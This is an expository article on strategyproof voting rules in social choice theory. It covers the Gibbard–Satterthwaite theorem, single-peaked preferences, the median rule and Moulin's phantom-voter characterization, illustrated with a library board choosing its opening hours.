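# Strategyproof collective choice on single-peaked and other restricted preference domains

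## Background: honest voting and restricted preferences

Social choice theory, a branch of economics and political theory, studies how a group can turn its members' differing preferences into one decision. A long-standing difficulty is that members may misreport their preferences. A voter who expects a favourite candidate to lose may vote for a tolerable one instead, and a committee member may exaggerate a demand to move the compromise closer to what they want. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting. For most kinds of decision, no attractive rule is strategyproof. Attractive strategyproof rules do exist when the possible outcomes lie along a line and each person likes outcomes less as they move away from a favourite point in either direction.

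### Alternatives, profiles and rules

The alternatives are the possible outcomes, and the group must pick exactly one. Suppose Ruth, Omar and Ingrid sit on the board of a library and must decide how many hours a week it opens. The alternatives are the numbers from 0 to 168, the length of a week in hours.

Each voter has a preference ordering, a ranking of the alternatives from best to worst. It shows which of any two alternatives the voter prefers, but not how strongly. Most of what follows assumes there are no ties. With m alternatives there are m! (m factorial) orderings without ties, which is 6 for three alternatives, 24 for four and 3,628,800 for ten. The preference domain is the set of orderings that voters are assumed to be able to hold, and a profile is a list with one ordering for each voter. A rule is a function that assigns one alternative to every possible profile of reports. A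 voter's true ordering can't be observed, so the rule can depend only on the ordering she reports.

### What goes wrong with an average

Ruth wants the library to open for 30 hours, Omar for 40 and Ingrid for 50. The board takes the average of the three numbers. If all three report honestly, the library opens for 40 hours. But if Ruth writes down 0, the average is (0 + 40 + 50) / 3 = 30, which is what she wanted.

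To get exactly 30, Ruth has to know that the other two reports add up to 90. Even without knowing that, she gains by lowering her report whenever she expects the average to be somewhat above 30. Omar and Ingrid can reason the same way. If all three know one another's wishes and keep adjusting until nobody can do better, Ruth and Omar report 0, Ingrid reports 150, and the library opens for 50 hours. Ruth and Omar would both like fewer hours, but neither can report less than zero. Ingrid gets her way only because the scale has more room above her favourite than below the others'. If the highest allowed report were 100, Ruth would report 0, Omar 20 and Ingrid 100, and the average would be 40.

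### Six properties of rules

A voter's peak is their most preferred alternative. With that word in hand, the properties that matter most are quick to define.

- A rule is strategyproof if no voter can ever get a better outcome by misreporting, whatever the others report. Majority voting between two alternatives qualifies, since a vote against one's own favourite can only hurt it.
- A rule is anonymous if it treats all voters alike. Averaging is anonymous; a vote in which the chair's ballot counts double is not.
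- A rule is unanimous if it chooses an alternative whenever that alternative is everyone's peak. A rule that fixes the hours at 35 regardless of the reports fails this.
- A rule is efficient if it never chooses an alternative when another is better for some voter and worse for none. Opening for 10 hours would be inefficient if Ruth, Omar and Ingrid all preferred 30.
- A rule is dictatorial if one particular voter always gets their favourite among the outcomes that the rule can produce, as when the board simply adopts Omar's number every time.
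- A rule is tops-only if it uses only the voters' peaks. Averaging is tops-only. The Borda count, which awards an alternative points for its place in each voter's full ranking, is not.

Strategyproofness is a demanding property because it must hold whatever the other voters report. Weymark (2004), in *Strategy-Proofness and the Tops-Only Property*, defines a rule as manipulable if at even one profile some person can get a preferred outcome by reporting falsely, and as strategyproof otherwise. A voter under a strategyproof rule can therefore report honestly without needing any beliefs about anyone else.

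A rule can have some of these properties without the others. If each member's satisfaction falls on both sides of a favourite number, averaging is anonymous, unanimous, efficient and tops-only, but not strategyproof. Dictatorship is strategyproof and has all the other properties except anonymity, because only one member's vote counts.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard, in 1973, and Mark Satterthwaite, in 1975, proved that if voters may hold any ordering of the alternatives, every strategyproof rule that can produce at least three alternatives is dictatorial. When orderings cannot contain ties, the converse also holds, because a dictator has no reason to lie and nobody else's ballot matters.

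The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem's condition of at least three outcomes counts only outcomes the rule can select. A rule that holds a majority vote between two fixed candidates out of ten is strategyproof and not dictatorial, but the other eight can never win. The theorem also shows that an opportunity to manipulate exists, but not how often one occurs.

Under plurality voting, where the alternative with the most first places wins, a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. Of seven voters, for example, three might rank *a* first, three *b* first, and the seventh *c* above *b* above *a*. If everyone votes honestly and ties go to the alphabetically earlier alternative, *a* wins, which is the seventh voter's worst result. That voter can make *b* win by claiming to like it best.

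Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, about turning individual rankings into a collective ranking, is more famous than the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. But Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, consider Gibbard–Satterthwaite perhaps the more problematic of the two for voting.

### Option sets

The easiest way to see why the theorem holds, and where it might fail, is to look at a rule from one voter's perspective. If every report except Ruth's is fixed, the outcomes she can bring about by varying her own report form her option set, which some authors call her menu. This set depends only on the other voters' reports.

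A rule is strategyproof exactly when every voter always receives their favourite alternative from their own option set. If Ruth ever received less than the best alternative in her option set, she could get the best one by lying. If she always receives the best one, no lie can help, because every lie gets her an alternative from the same set. *Power and freedom in mechanisms* (Basteck and Lojkine, 2025) credits this result to Peter Hammond (1979), and Barberà's *Strategy-proof rules for the choice of multiattribute alternatives* presents it as another definition of strategyproofness.

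Averaging fails this test. If the other two voters report 40 and 50, Ruth can produce any average from 30 (by reporting 0) to 86 (by reporting 168). Her favourite, 30, is in this option set, but reporting it honestly gives her 40. In a yes/no majority vote, a voter's option set contains both answers if the others are evenly split and only one otherwise, and voting honestly always gets the voter the best answer in the set. A dictator's option set contains every attainable outcome, while everyone else's contains only one.

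The principle also helps explain rules to the people who use them. For procedures that assign applicants to institutions, *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (2022) recommends descriptions that first work out an applicant's menu from the other applicants' reports and only then use the applicant's own ranking, so the applicant can see at once that lying is pointless.

One consequence, as Weymark notes, is that a strategyproof rule chooses *x* whenever *x* is every voter's favourite among the attainable alternatives. Since *x* is attainable, some profile produces it. We can replace the reports in that profile with the voters' actual orderings, one voter at a time. At each replacement, *x* is in that voter's option set because it was the previous outcome, and it is the voter's favourite, so it remains the outcome.

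Barberà and Peleg (1990), in *Strategy-proof voting schemes with continuous preferences*, gave a new and direct proof of an impossibility theorem of this kind, and Weymark credits their use of option sets with much of the later revival of the field. For two voters, without ties, an option-set argument takes four steps. Suppose Ruth and Omar use a strategyproof rule with at least three attainable alternatives, and each may rank them in any order.

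1. Ruth's favourite, *x*, is always in Omar's option set. Some pair of reports produces *x*. Keep Omar's report from that pair: *x* is then in Ruth's option set, so she gets it by reporting her true ordering. Omar can therefore bring *x* about against that ordering.
2. Omar's option set depends only on Ruth's favourite. Suppose that the orderings P and Q both put *x* first, and that Omar can obtain *z* when Ruth reports P but not when she reports Q. Let Omar rank *z* first and *x* second. He gets *z* against P and *x* against Q, so Ruth, if she truly holds P, gains by reporting Q.
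3. When Ruth's favourite is *x*, Omar's option set contains either *x* alone or every attainable alternative. Suppose that it contains some other alternative *y* but lacks *z*. Let Omar rank *z* first and *y* second, and let Ruth rank *x* first and *z* above *y*. Honest reports produce *y*. If Ruth pretends that *z* is her favourite, *z* enters Omar's option set by step 1, he gets it, and she is better off.
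4. Whichever case holds for one favourite of Ruth's holds for all of them. Suppose that Omar can obtain only *x* when Ruth puts *x* on top, but anything when she puts *y* on top. Let Ruth rank *y* first, *x* second and *z* below both, and let Omar rank *z* first. Honest reports produce *z*, and Ruth does better by pretending that *x* is her favourite.

So either Omar's option set always contains only Ruth's favourite, and Ruth is the dictator, or it always contains every alternative, and Omar is the dictator. An induction on the number of voters extends the result to larger groups.

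### The way out

Some ways around the theorem let a rule use payments or chance. If the members can pay one another, an outcome consists of a decision and a set of payments, and people who prefer more money to less no longer hold arbitrary orderings over such outcomes. If the rule may use chance, the group can draw one ballot at random and adopt its first choice. A ballot matters only if it is drawn, so a member gains nothing by falsifying it. But it may be inappropriate for the library board to charge its members for their opinions, and the board may not want a lottery that could set the hours at one member's extreme choice.

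If a voting rule can't use money or chance, must not have a dictator, and must choose among more than two outcomes, the only assumption left to relax is that voters may hold any ordering of the alternatives. Barberà lists restricted preference domains as "one way out". Not every restriction works, since Barberà and Peleg proved that the impossibility remains even when voters hold only continuous preferences, roughly those in which a slight change to an alternative never causes an abrupt change in how a voter ranks it. The restriction has to rule out the particular orderings that give voters a reason to lie.

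### Single-peaked preferences

The most widely used restriction in this field assumes an axis, a common left-to-right ordering of the alternatives. A preference is single-peaked if it has one peak and, of any two alternatives on the same side of that peak, the nearer ranks higher. Suppose the alternatives are 20, 30, 40 and 50 hours, in that order. The ranking 30, 40, 50, 20 is single-peaked because 40 ranks above 50 to the right of the peak, and 20 is the only alternative to the left. The ranking 30, 50, 40, 20 is not single-peaked, because 40 lies between the peak and 50 but ranks below 50. A board member could sensibly hold that second ranking, for instance if 50 hours would justify hiring another librarian and 40 would only stretch the present staff.

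Single-peakedness does not restrict how a voter ranks alternatives on opposite sides of the peak. The voter who ranks 30, 40, 50, 20 prefers an outcome 20 hours above the peak to one 10 hours below it. The definition also uses only the order of preferences, not their strength. Symmetry is a further restriction. Massó and Moreno de Barreda (2010), in *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness*, found that a strictly larger class of rules is strategyproof when all preferences are symmetric as well as single-peaked. One would expect the class to grow, since a smaller domain includes fewer preferences that could give a voter a motive to lie.

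Even without symmetry, the restriction is severe. The worst alternative in a single-peaked ranking must sit at one end of the axis. The next worst must sit at an end of what remains, and so on, which gives two choices at each step until one alternative is left. With m alternatives, a given axis therefore allows 2^(m − 1) single-peaked rankings, which is 8 of the 24 possible rankings for four alternatives and 512 of the 3,628,800 for ten.

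All voters have to share the axis. Suppose three voters rank the alternatives *a, b, c*; *b, c, a*; and *c, a, b*. Each ranking is single-peaked on some axis, but no axis suits all three, because each alternative comes last in one ranking and a single-peaked ranking never puts the middle alternative last. Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2019), in *Arrow on domain conditions*, point out that if one axis is fixed in advance, single-peakedness is a property of each person's preference alone. If the axis could change from profile to profile, the reports open to one voter would depend on what the others had reported, and it would be unclear what strategyproofness meant.

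The three rankings above are also the standard example of a majority cycle, since two of the three voters prefer *a* to *b*, two prefer *b* to *c*, and two prefer *c* to *a*. Duncan Black introduced single-peaked preferences in 1948 and showed that they make such cycles impossible. Arrow discussed them in 1951 as a way to avoid the impossibility in his own theorem. According to Barberà and colleagues, Arrow mentioned strategic voting but did not develop the point.

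Single-peaked preferences arise naturally in several situations. People may want a public service as close as possible to their home on a road, or a candidate as close as possible to their own position between left and right. Such preferences also arise when two uses compete for one budget, as when every extra hour a library opens leaves less money for books, if people favour a balance of the two.

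Single-peakedness can block step 3 of the impossibility proof, where Ruth ranked *x* first and preferred *z* to *y*. No single-peaked preference does this if *y* lies between *x* and *z* on the axis. Omar's option set can then contain *x* and *y* but not *z* without giving Ruth a reason to lie, so a strategyproof rule no longer has to make one voter a dictator. The median rule, which chooses the middle reported peak, gives voters intermediate option sets like this one.

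## The median rule on a line

Under the median rule, each voter reports a peak, and the rule sorts the reports along the axis and chooses the middle one. Let the number of voters, n, be odd for now, so that the middle report is the one in position (n + 1)/2. If Ruth, Omar and Ingrid report 30, 40 and 50, the library opens for 40 hours. Ruth could pull the average down to 30 by reporting 0, but the median would still be 40, because the sorted reports would be 0, 40 and 50.

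The median rule uses only the order of the alternatives, not the distances between them, so it works for candidates ordered from left to right as well as for hours. Moulin (2017), in *One-dimensional mechanism design*, points out that when a rule uses only peaks, a voter need not work out how she compares outcomes on opposite sides of her peak. The median rule is anonymous, tops-only and unanimous. It is also efficient, because the outcome is always some voter's peak, and that voter would be worse off with any other outcome.

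### Why no single voter can gain

Fix the other voters' reports in any way, and let M be the median when Ruth reports her true peak.

1. If Ruth's peak is M, she already has her favourite.
2. If Ruth's peak lies to the left of M, she can report something else at or to the left of M, and M stays in the middle because her report has not crossed it. Or she can report something to the right of M. Then one report has crossed from left to right, and the median either stays at M or moves right. She has no way to move it left.
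3. If Ruth's peak lies to the right of M, the same argument runs in mirror image, and she can only leave the median in place or push it further left.

Only this step uses Ruth's preferences. In the second case, every outcome other than M that she can bring about lies to the right of M, on the same side of her peak but further away. Since her preferences are single-peaked, she ranks all of these outcomes below M. In the third case, she likewise ranks everything to the left of M below M, so no lie helps her.

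The counting in the three cases holds whatever the voters want, but the last step requires single-peaked preferences. Suppose Ruth is replaced by the board member whose ranking, 30, 50, 40, 20, was not single-peaked. If she reports her true first choice, 30, the library opens for 40 hours, her third choice. If she reports 50, the list becomes 40, 50, 50, and she gets her second choice. Omar and Ingrid still cannot gain by lying, because the proof requires single-peaked preferences only of the voter who is considering a lie.

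Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, credits Duncan Black's 1948 article with first observing this, while Moulin credits Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson's 1961 work. Dummett and Farquharson also conjectured that no voting rule is strategyproof when preferences are unrestricted, which Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved twelve years later.

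### The outcomes within one voter's reach

Option sets give a second proof. Suppose Omar and Ingrid report 40 and 50. If Ruth reports anything below 40, the outcome is 40. If she reports a number from 40 to 50, the outcome is that number, and if she reports anything above 50, the outcome is 50. Her option set is therefore the interval from 40 to 50. Her peak is 30, so the best point of that interval for her is 40, which she gets by reporting honestly.

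With more voters, sort the n − 1 other reports and call the two in the middle L and R. The outcome is the median of L, R and Ruth's report, so her option set is the interval from L to R. Weymark proves that for any single-peaked preference, the best point of a closed interval is the median of its two endpoints and the peak. An honest report therefore always gets Ruth the best outcome in her option set. She doesn't need to know L or R, because the outcome is always the point in the interval nearest the peak she reports.

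### The median beats every alternative

Black studied committees that decide by majority vote between pairs of alternatives. He proved that with an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences, the median peak is a Condorcet winner, meaning that it beats every other alternative in such a vote.

To prove this, let M be the median and *y* any alternative to its right. At least (n + 1)/2 voters, a majority, have their peaks at M or to the left of it. They all prefer M to *y*, because *y* lies beyond M on the same side of their peaks. The mirror argument covers alternatives to the left. In a vote between 40 and 41 hours, for instance, Ruth and Omar outvote Ingrid.

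If the library can open for any whole number of hours from 0 to 168, there are 14,196 pairs to vote on. The median rule finds the option that beats every other from just three numbers, and because the rule is strategyproof, the board can expect those numbers to be true. Black's result depends heavily on the alternatives forming a line. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, note that it does not extend to elections where candidates differ in more than one dimension. For those elections they give a weaker result, with conditions under which the average voter's favourite is unbeatable if a challenger needs a 64% majority.

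### Outliers and unreported preferences

In a recent preprint, *Peak-Robust Voting Rules*, Nakada and Yoshimura (2026) connect the majority property with statistics, where the median has long been valued as an estimate that a few outliers cannot move far. They treat the reported peaks as data about the group's opinion and do not assume that anyone might lie. They allow a rule to return several alternatives at once and require it to meet three conditions.

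- The rule is efficient.
- It is peak-robust. Whoever collects only peaks doesn't know how voters compare outcomes on opposite sides of them. So if the rule chooses *a* and leaves out *x*, no majority may prefer *x* to *a* under any single-peaked preferences that fit the reported peaks.
- It is tail-invariant, meaning that changes in the lowest and the highest report do not affect the result as long as the reports between them stay the same.

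For an odd number of voters, they prove that the median rule is the only one that meets all three conditions. If a rule must return a single alternative, peak-robustness alone is enough, because the median beats every other alternative by Black's theorem. The other two conditions exclude rules that return long lists. One such rule returns every alternative when the reports span the whole axis, and the median otherwise. It is efficient and peak-robust, but a change in one extreme report can switch it from returning every alternative to returning only one.

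Nakada and Yoshimura also study a weaker demand, that no alternative outside the chosen set beats one inside it under every set of preferences that fits the peaks. Together with some conditions on symmetry and consistency, this leads to what they call quantile rules, which discard a fixed number of reports at each end and return everything between the remaining extremes. If seven members report 20, 30, 35, 40, 45, 50 and 100, and the rule discards one report at each end, it returns the range from 30 to 50. The range always includes the median, but the board still has to choose within it.

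Their larger point is that resistance to lying and resistance to outliers are different properties. The rule that always adopts the smallest report is strategyproof, yet one person who sincerely wants the library closed can close it, even if everyone else wants it open. The median resists both lying and outliers, which is another reason to use it, but the new theorem changes little for a board that fears only dishonesty.

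### Coalitions

A strategyproof rule may still be open to manipulation by groups. The median rule is also group-strategyproof, meaning that no coalition of voters can misreport so that all its members are better off. Suppose a coalition moves the outcome from M to some *y* on its right. If every voter whose peak is at or to the left of M still reported a point at or to the left of M, a majority of reports would stay there, and so would the median. So at least one of these voters must be in the coalition and have reported a point to the right of M. That voter prefers M to *y* and is therefore worse off. The same argument applies to coalitions that move the outcome left.

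The argument proves a stronger property than the definition requires. No coalition can misreport in a way that helps some of its members without harming another, a condition Moulin calls strong group-strategyproofness. He adds that preventing manipulation by groups is in general considerably more demanding than preventing it by individuals, but that voting on a line is an exception. Peleg and Sudhölter (1999), in *Single-peakedness and coalition-proofness*, observe that the median peak is the outcome of a strong Nash equilibrium, a set of reports from which no group can deviate and make all its members better off.

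Suppose Ingrid wants more than 40 hours. She needs Ruth or Omar to report more than 40, and both would regret the result. But the proof assumes that board members care only about the library's hours. If Ingrid can offer Omar money, or her vote on some other matter, he may be better off reporting 50.

### An even number of voters

Suppose a fourth member, Lena, joins the board with a peak of 64. The sorted peaks are now 30, 40, 50, and 64, so the left median is 40 and the right median is 50. In a vote between the two, Ruth and Omar prefer 40, while Ingrid and Lena prefer 50.

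The obvious compromise is the midpoint, 45. But if Omar reports 30 instead of 40, the middle entries become 30 and 50, and the midpoint moves to 40, his favourite. Ingrid can likewise move it to 50 by reporting 60. If both lie, the library opens for 45 hours, just as if both had been honest, but either would do worse by being honest while the other lied. The midpoint averages two voters' reports, so it again gives them a reason to exaggerate.

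Always choosing the left median is strategyproof, and so is always choosing the right one, because the proof for a single voter works for any fixed position in the sorted list of reports. However, a fixed choice favours one end of the axis. Always choosing the left median, for example, is equivalent to adding a permanent vote for 0 hours and taking the median of the five votes.

According to Weymark, Black's own solution was to let one individual break ties. If that person is Lena, she picks 50 over 40. Counting her vote twice would give the same result, because the median of 30, 40, 50, 64 and 64 is 50. Nobody gains by lying under this rule either, but it is no longer anonymous.

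The board can't safely let the reports decide which median to use. If it takes whichever median is nearer to the average, a member can gain by misreporting. The average of 30, 40, 50 and 64 is 46, so the rule picks 50. If Ruth, whose peak is 30, reports 10 instead, the average falls to 41 and the rule picks 40, which she prefers. Nakada and Yoshimura point out that any choice between the two medians satisfies their criteria. Strategyproofness is stricter here because it rules out choosing by the average.

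### Limits of the guarantee

Strategyproofness makes honesty a weakly dominant strategy, as Massó and Moreno de Barreda put it. A voter never does worse by reporting honestly, but often does no better. With Omar at 40 and Ingrid at 50, Ruth gets 40 hours whether she reports 30, 12 or 0. A careless or spiteful voter may therefore lose nothing by reporting falsely.

In large groups, most single votes change nothing. With 101 voters, each voter's option set is the interval from the 50th to the 51st of the other 100 reports. If both are 40, which is quite likely when people favour round numbers, the option set contains only 40. The voter then has no reason to lie, but also little reason to think hard about where her peak is.

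The median rule also has equilibria in which voters misreport. Suppose that Ruth, Omar and Ingrid all report 100. The library opens for 100 hours, though all three would prefer 50, and none of them can change this alone because the other two reports fix the median at 100. It's hard to see why voters would all report 100, since doing so is never better for any of them than honesty and sometimes worse. Any two of them could also get a better outcome by both reporting honestly. But the theorem shows only that honesty is safe, not that people will be honest.

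The most serious objection to the median rule is that it ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose 51 residents want 40 hours and would barely notice a change to 60, while 49 work long shifts and can use the library only if it opens for 60. The median is 40. If the longer hours would lower the well-being of each of the 51 by one unit and raise that of each of the 49 by ten, choosing 40 avoids a total loss of 51 but forgoes a total gain of 490. Asking people how strongly they feel would not fix this, because anyone who could shift the outcome by claiming to care more would have a reason to do so.

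This matters more when voters' stakes are more unequal. If every voter loses the same amount for each hour between the outcome and their peak, the median minimizes the total loss. Moving the outcome one hour to the right of the median takes it an hour farther from at least (n + 1)/2 voters' peaks and an hour closer to at most (n − 1)/2, and the same holds to the left. With peaks of 30, 40 and 80, the median of 40 gives a total loss of 50 hours, while the average of 50 gives 60.

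When the stakes are unequal, a planner who cares about total welfare can look for a better strategyproof rule than the simple median. In *Optimal Mechanism Design without Money*, Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2013) study this problem for voters with linear utility who cannot pay one another. They find that the deterministic rules that make honesty a dominant strategy are equivalent to medians of the real votes and some fixed ones, and they look for the planner's best rule among them.

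## Moulin's characterization: medians with phantom voters

Gershkov and colleagues search for the planner's best rule among those that take the median of the real votes and some fixed votes. Economists call the fixed votes phantom voters, and the designer sets them before anyone reports. Choosing the left median of four reports, as above, amounts to adding a phantom vote for 0 hours and taking the median of all five.

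Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that, with single-peaked preferences on a line, every strategyproof rule that treats voters alike and uses only their peaks is a median of real and phantom votes. A designer who wants such a rule therefore only has to decide where to put the phantoms.

### Three theorems

Suppose n voters report peaks x₁, …, xₙ on a scale from 0 to 1. (Dividing the library's hours by 168 puts them on this scale.) All three theorems concern tops-only rules.

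1. A rule is anonymous and strategyproof if and only if there are n + 1 fixed points p₀ ≤ p₁ ≤ … ≤ pₙ such that the outcome is always the median of x₁, …, xₙ, p₀, …, pₙ.
2. A rule is anonymous, strategyproof and efficient if and only if it is a median of this kind with only n − 1 fixed points.
3. A rule is strategyproof, whether or not it is anonymous, if and only if it has the form

   outcome = min over all S ⊆ N of max(a_S, the peaks of the members of S).

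In the third formula, N is the set of all voters, S ranges over its subsets (coalitions), including the empty one, and a_S is a fixed point that the designer assigns to S. If one coalition contains another, the larger one's fixed point is never to the right of the smaller one's. For the empty coalition, the maximum is just its fixed point.

The medians in the first two theorems are over 2n + 1 and 2n − 1 entries. Both numbers are odd, so there is always a single middle entry, even when the number of voters, n, is even.

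Moulin took all real numbers as the alternatives. Weymark proves the theorems for any set of at least two points on the line, so they also hold when the alternatives are whole hours or a few candidates ordered from left to right. He also supplies many details that Moulin's proof of the third theorem left out.

A Soviet school studied similar rules in parallel. From 1969, V. N. Burkov and his colleagues at the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow developed a "theory of active systems", which deals with organizations whose governing body plans with information that its subordinates may falsify. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov 2026) matches their "active expertise" mechanisms with the generalized median rules, and reports that researchers in the two traditions did not cite each other in the early years. Novikov leads the successor school, so he has a stake in the comparison.

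### Four rules for three voters

With three voters, an anonymous and efficient rule has two phantoms. Four choices of phantoms give these outcomes:

| Phantoms | What the rule chooses | Peaks 0, 0, 1 | Peaks 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | the median peak | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0 and 0 | the lowest peak | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 and 1 | the highest peak | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1/3 and 2/3 | the median with evenly spaced phantoms | 1/3 | 1/3 |

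Phantoms at opposite ends cancel, so the first rule is the plain median. The last is the uniform-phantom rule. When the peaks are 0, 0 and 1, the peaks and phantoms in order are 0, 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1, and the rule chooses the median, 1/3. No voter's peak is 1/3, but the choice is efficient because moving left hurts the third voter and moving right hurts the first two.

The average of 0, 0 and 1 is also 1/3. On the second set of peaks, the average is 0.4, while the uniform-phantom rule gives 1/3. The voter at 0.9 could raise the average by reporting 1, but that report would not change the uniform-phantom outcome, because the median of 0.1, 0.2, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 is still 1/3.

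If the alternatives are the whole hours from 0 to 168, there are 14,365 ways to place two phantoms, and each gives the board a different rule.

### A report matters only when it crosses the outcome

Every median with phantoms is strategyproof, because phantoms are votes that a voter cannot change and the proof for the plain median still applies. The surprising half of Moulin's result is that no other rule in the class he considers is strategyproof. The proof uses a property that Border and Jordan named uncompromisingness in 1983, under which a voter whose peak lies on one side of the outcome cannot move the outcome by reporting any other point on that side.

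Every strategyproof tops-only rule has this property. Suppose that Ruth's peak lies to the left of the outcome y.

1. No report of hers can move the outcome to the left. If some report brought about a point z to the left of y, some people with Ruth's peak would prefer z to y. When z lies between the peak and y, all of them would. When z lies on the far side of the peak, those who mind too many hours much more than too few would. The rule sees only peaks, so it has to be safe against all of these people.
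2. No report to the left of y can move the outcome to the right. Suppose that reporting s, a point to the left of y, gave an outcome w to the right of y. A voter whose true peak is s could then report Ruth's peak instead and get y, which lies between s and w and is therefore better for that voter.

A counting argument now yields the phantoms. Suppose any set of reports has outcome y, with L voters reporting points to the left of y, R voters points to the right, and E voters exactly y. If we move the reports of the L voters to 0 and those of the R voters to 1, one at a time, the outcome stays at y throughout by uncompromisingness.

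Let p_k be the outcome when k voters report 1 and the rest report 0. Under an anonymous rule it doesn't matter which k voters report 1, so there are only n + 1 such outcomes, p₀ to pₙ. If E = 0, every voter now reports 0 or 1, and y = p_R. If E > 0, moving the remaining E voters to 0 cannot raise the outcome and moving them to 1 cannot lower it, so p_R ≤ y ≤ p_(R+E).

The R + 1 points p₀ to p_R lie at or to the left of y, as do L + E of the real votes. That makes at least n + 1 of the 2n + 1 entries. The L + 1 points p_(R+E) to pₙ lie at or to the right of y, as do R + E of the real votes, which again makes at least n + 1. So y is the median of the whole list.

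This argument also shows that the phantom p_k is the outcome when k voters want the top of the scale and everyone else wants the bottom. We can therefore find all the phantoms of an unfamiliar rule of this type by trying n + 1 sets of ballots, one for each k from 0 to n.

Efficiency fixes two of the n + 1 phantoms. If everyone reports 0, the outcome has to be 0, so p₀ = 0, and likewise pₙ = 1. These two cancel in the median, which leaves n − 1 phantoms. Conversely, n real votes outnumber n − 1 phantoms, so the median cannot fall outside the range of the real peaks, and with single-peaked preferences every point in that range is efficient. Weymark shows that a strategyproof rule in this family is efficient if every alternative can be chosen.

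In *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021) derive from uncompromisingness that when one voter changes her report, the outcome moves by at most the same distance. A member who writes 42 by mistake when she means 40 can therefore move the board's decision by at most two hours.

### Voters with unequal power

In the min–max formula, each coalition S can use its votes to keep the outcome from rising above a ceiling, which is its members' highest peak or a fixed point a_S, whichever is further right. The rule chooses the lowest of these ceilings. As Weymark shows, a_S is the outcome when the members of S all report the left end and everyone else reports the right end.

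Suppose that only Ruth and Omar decide, on a scale from 0 to 168 hours, with a fixed point of 168 for the empty coalition, 30 for Ruth alone, 60 for Omar alone and 0 for the two together. If Ruth reports 20 and Omar 80, the four ceilings are 168, 30, 80 and 80, so the library opens for 30 hours. If they swap reports, the ceilings are 168, 80, 60 and 80, and it opens for 60. If Ruth reports 45, the outcome is 45 whatever Omar reports. Ruth alone can set the hours anywhere from 30 to 60. The library opens for less than 30 or more than 60 only if both want that, and neither can gain by lying.

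The family also includes dictatorship, which results when the designer gives every coalition containing the dictator the fixed point 0 and every other coalition the right end of the scale. At the opposite extreme, if the fixed points depend only on a coalition's size, the formula reduces to a median with n + 1 phantoms. Moulin had proved the median and min–max theorems separately, and Weymark derived the first from the second by this route.

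The formula is impractical for large groups, because thirty voters form more than a billion coalitions. Jennings and colleagues sort the voters by their peaks and use only n + 1 extreme profiles. In these profiles, the k voters with the highest peaks report the right end and the others report the left end, for k from 0 to n. The outcome is the median of the real peaks and the fixed points for these profiles. In the example, the phantoms are 0, 30 and 168 when Ruth has the lower peak, and 0, 60 and 168 when Omar has it. When a rule treats voters unequally, the positions of the phantoms can therefore depend on the order of the voters' peaks.

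### When a rule can use more than peaks

The theorems assume that the rule is tops-only, which leaves open whether a strategyproof rule could also use the rest of the voters' rankings. Weymark shows that, on the domain of all single-peaked preferences, a strategyproof rule is tops-only exactly when its range, the set of outcomes it can produce, has no gaps.

Suppose the board always chooses between 30 and 50 hours by majority vote. This rule is strategyproof because there are only two possible outcomes. But if every member's peak is 40, the outcome depends on how many prefer 30 to 50, which cannot be determined from their peaks. The same construction works for any gap in a rule's range. When the range has no gap, each voter's option set is a closed interval, and the voter's best point in it depends only on their peak.

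An efficient rule cannot have a gap in its range, because every alternative must win when it is everyone's favourite. The second theorem therefore holds without the tops-only assumption. Weymark credits Barberà and Jackson with first noticing the connection between peaks and range in 1994. They also described the strategyproof rules with gaps, which need a way to break ties for voters who are indifferent between the two edges of a gap. Ching's 1997 version of the result assumes that the range is a closed interval.

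The results above assume that voters may hold any single-peaked preference. Gershkov and colleagues work with a smaller domain, in which each voter's utility from an alternative is a linear function of one private number. With four alternatives, such a model may allow the ranking 2, 3, 1, 4 but exclude 2, 3, 4, 1. A smaller domain can admit more strategyproof rules, so Moulin's results do not carry over automatically, but Gershkov and colleagues prove that his second theorem still holds.

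### Majorities that change along the scale

A designer who finds phantom voters hard to defend can describe the same rules using winning coalitions, as Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti did in 1993. For each point *a* on the axis, the rule lists the winning coalitions, which are those that can keep the outcome at or to the left of *a*. The outcome is the leftmost point at which the voters with peaks there or further left form a winning coalition. For the lists to be coherent, adding members to a winning coalition must leave it winning, and a coalition that wins at one point must also win at every point further right.

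For an anonymous rule, the list at each point reduces to a quota, a number of votes. With n + 1 phantoms in total, the quota at *a* is n + 1 minus the number of phantoms at or to the left of *a*. The plain median of three voters has a quota of two everywhere below the right end. The uniform-phantom rule requires three votes at points below 1/3, two from 1/3 up to 2/3, and one from 2/3 up to the right end. With peaks 0, 0 and 1, two votes are available from the start, but the quota doesn't fall to two until 1/3, so the outcome is 1/3.

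The required majority therefore changes at each phantom inside the scale. The uniform-phantom rule lets a majority of two choose any point between 1/3 and 2/3 but requires unanimity for any point outside that range. A board could adopt this as an ordinary voting procedure without knowing about phantoms.

A board must also rewrite its list of phantoms whenever it gains or loses a member. Jennings and colleagues replace the list with a single function g, the grading curve, which never decreases along the scale. The outcome is the highest point y for which the share of voters who report y or more is at least g(y). A constant curve at one half gives the median when the number of voters is odd. On a scale from 0 to 1, the curve g(y) = y gives uniform phantoms for every number of voters.

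They also prove that a single curve can describe an anonymous strategyproof rule for electorates of all sizes exactly when the rule is consistent. Under a consistent rule, two separate groups that reach the same outcome would still reach it if they merged. For example, if the boards of two branches of the library each choose 40 hours, the combined board would also choose 40.

### Uniform phantoms and proportionality

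A rule is proportional if, whenever every voter reports 0 or 1, the ends of the scale, the outcome is the share who report 1. With two voters at 0 and one at 1, a proportional rule chooses 1/3. Averaging is proportional, but the uniform-phantom median is the only strategyproof rule that is proportional.

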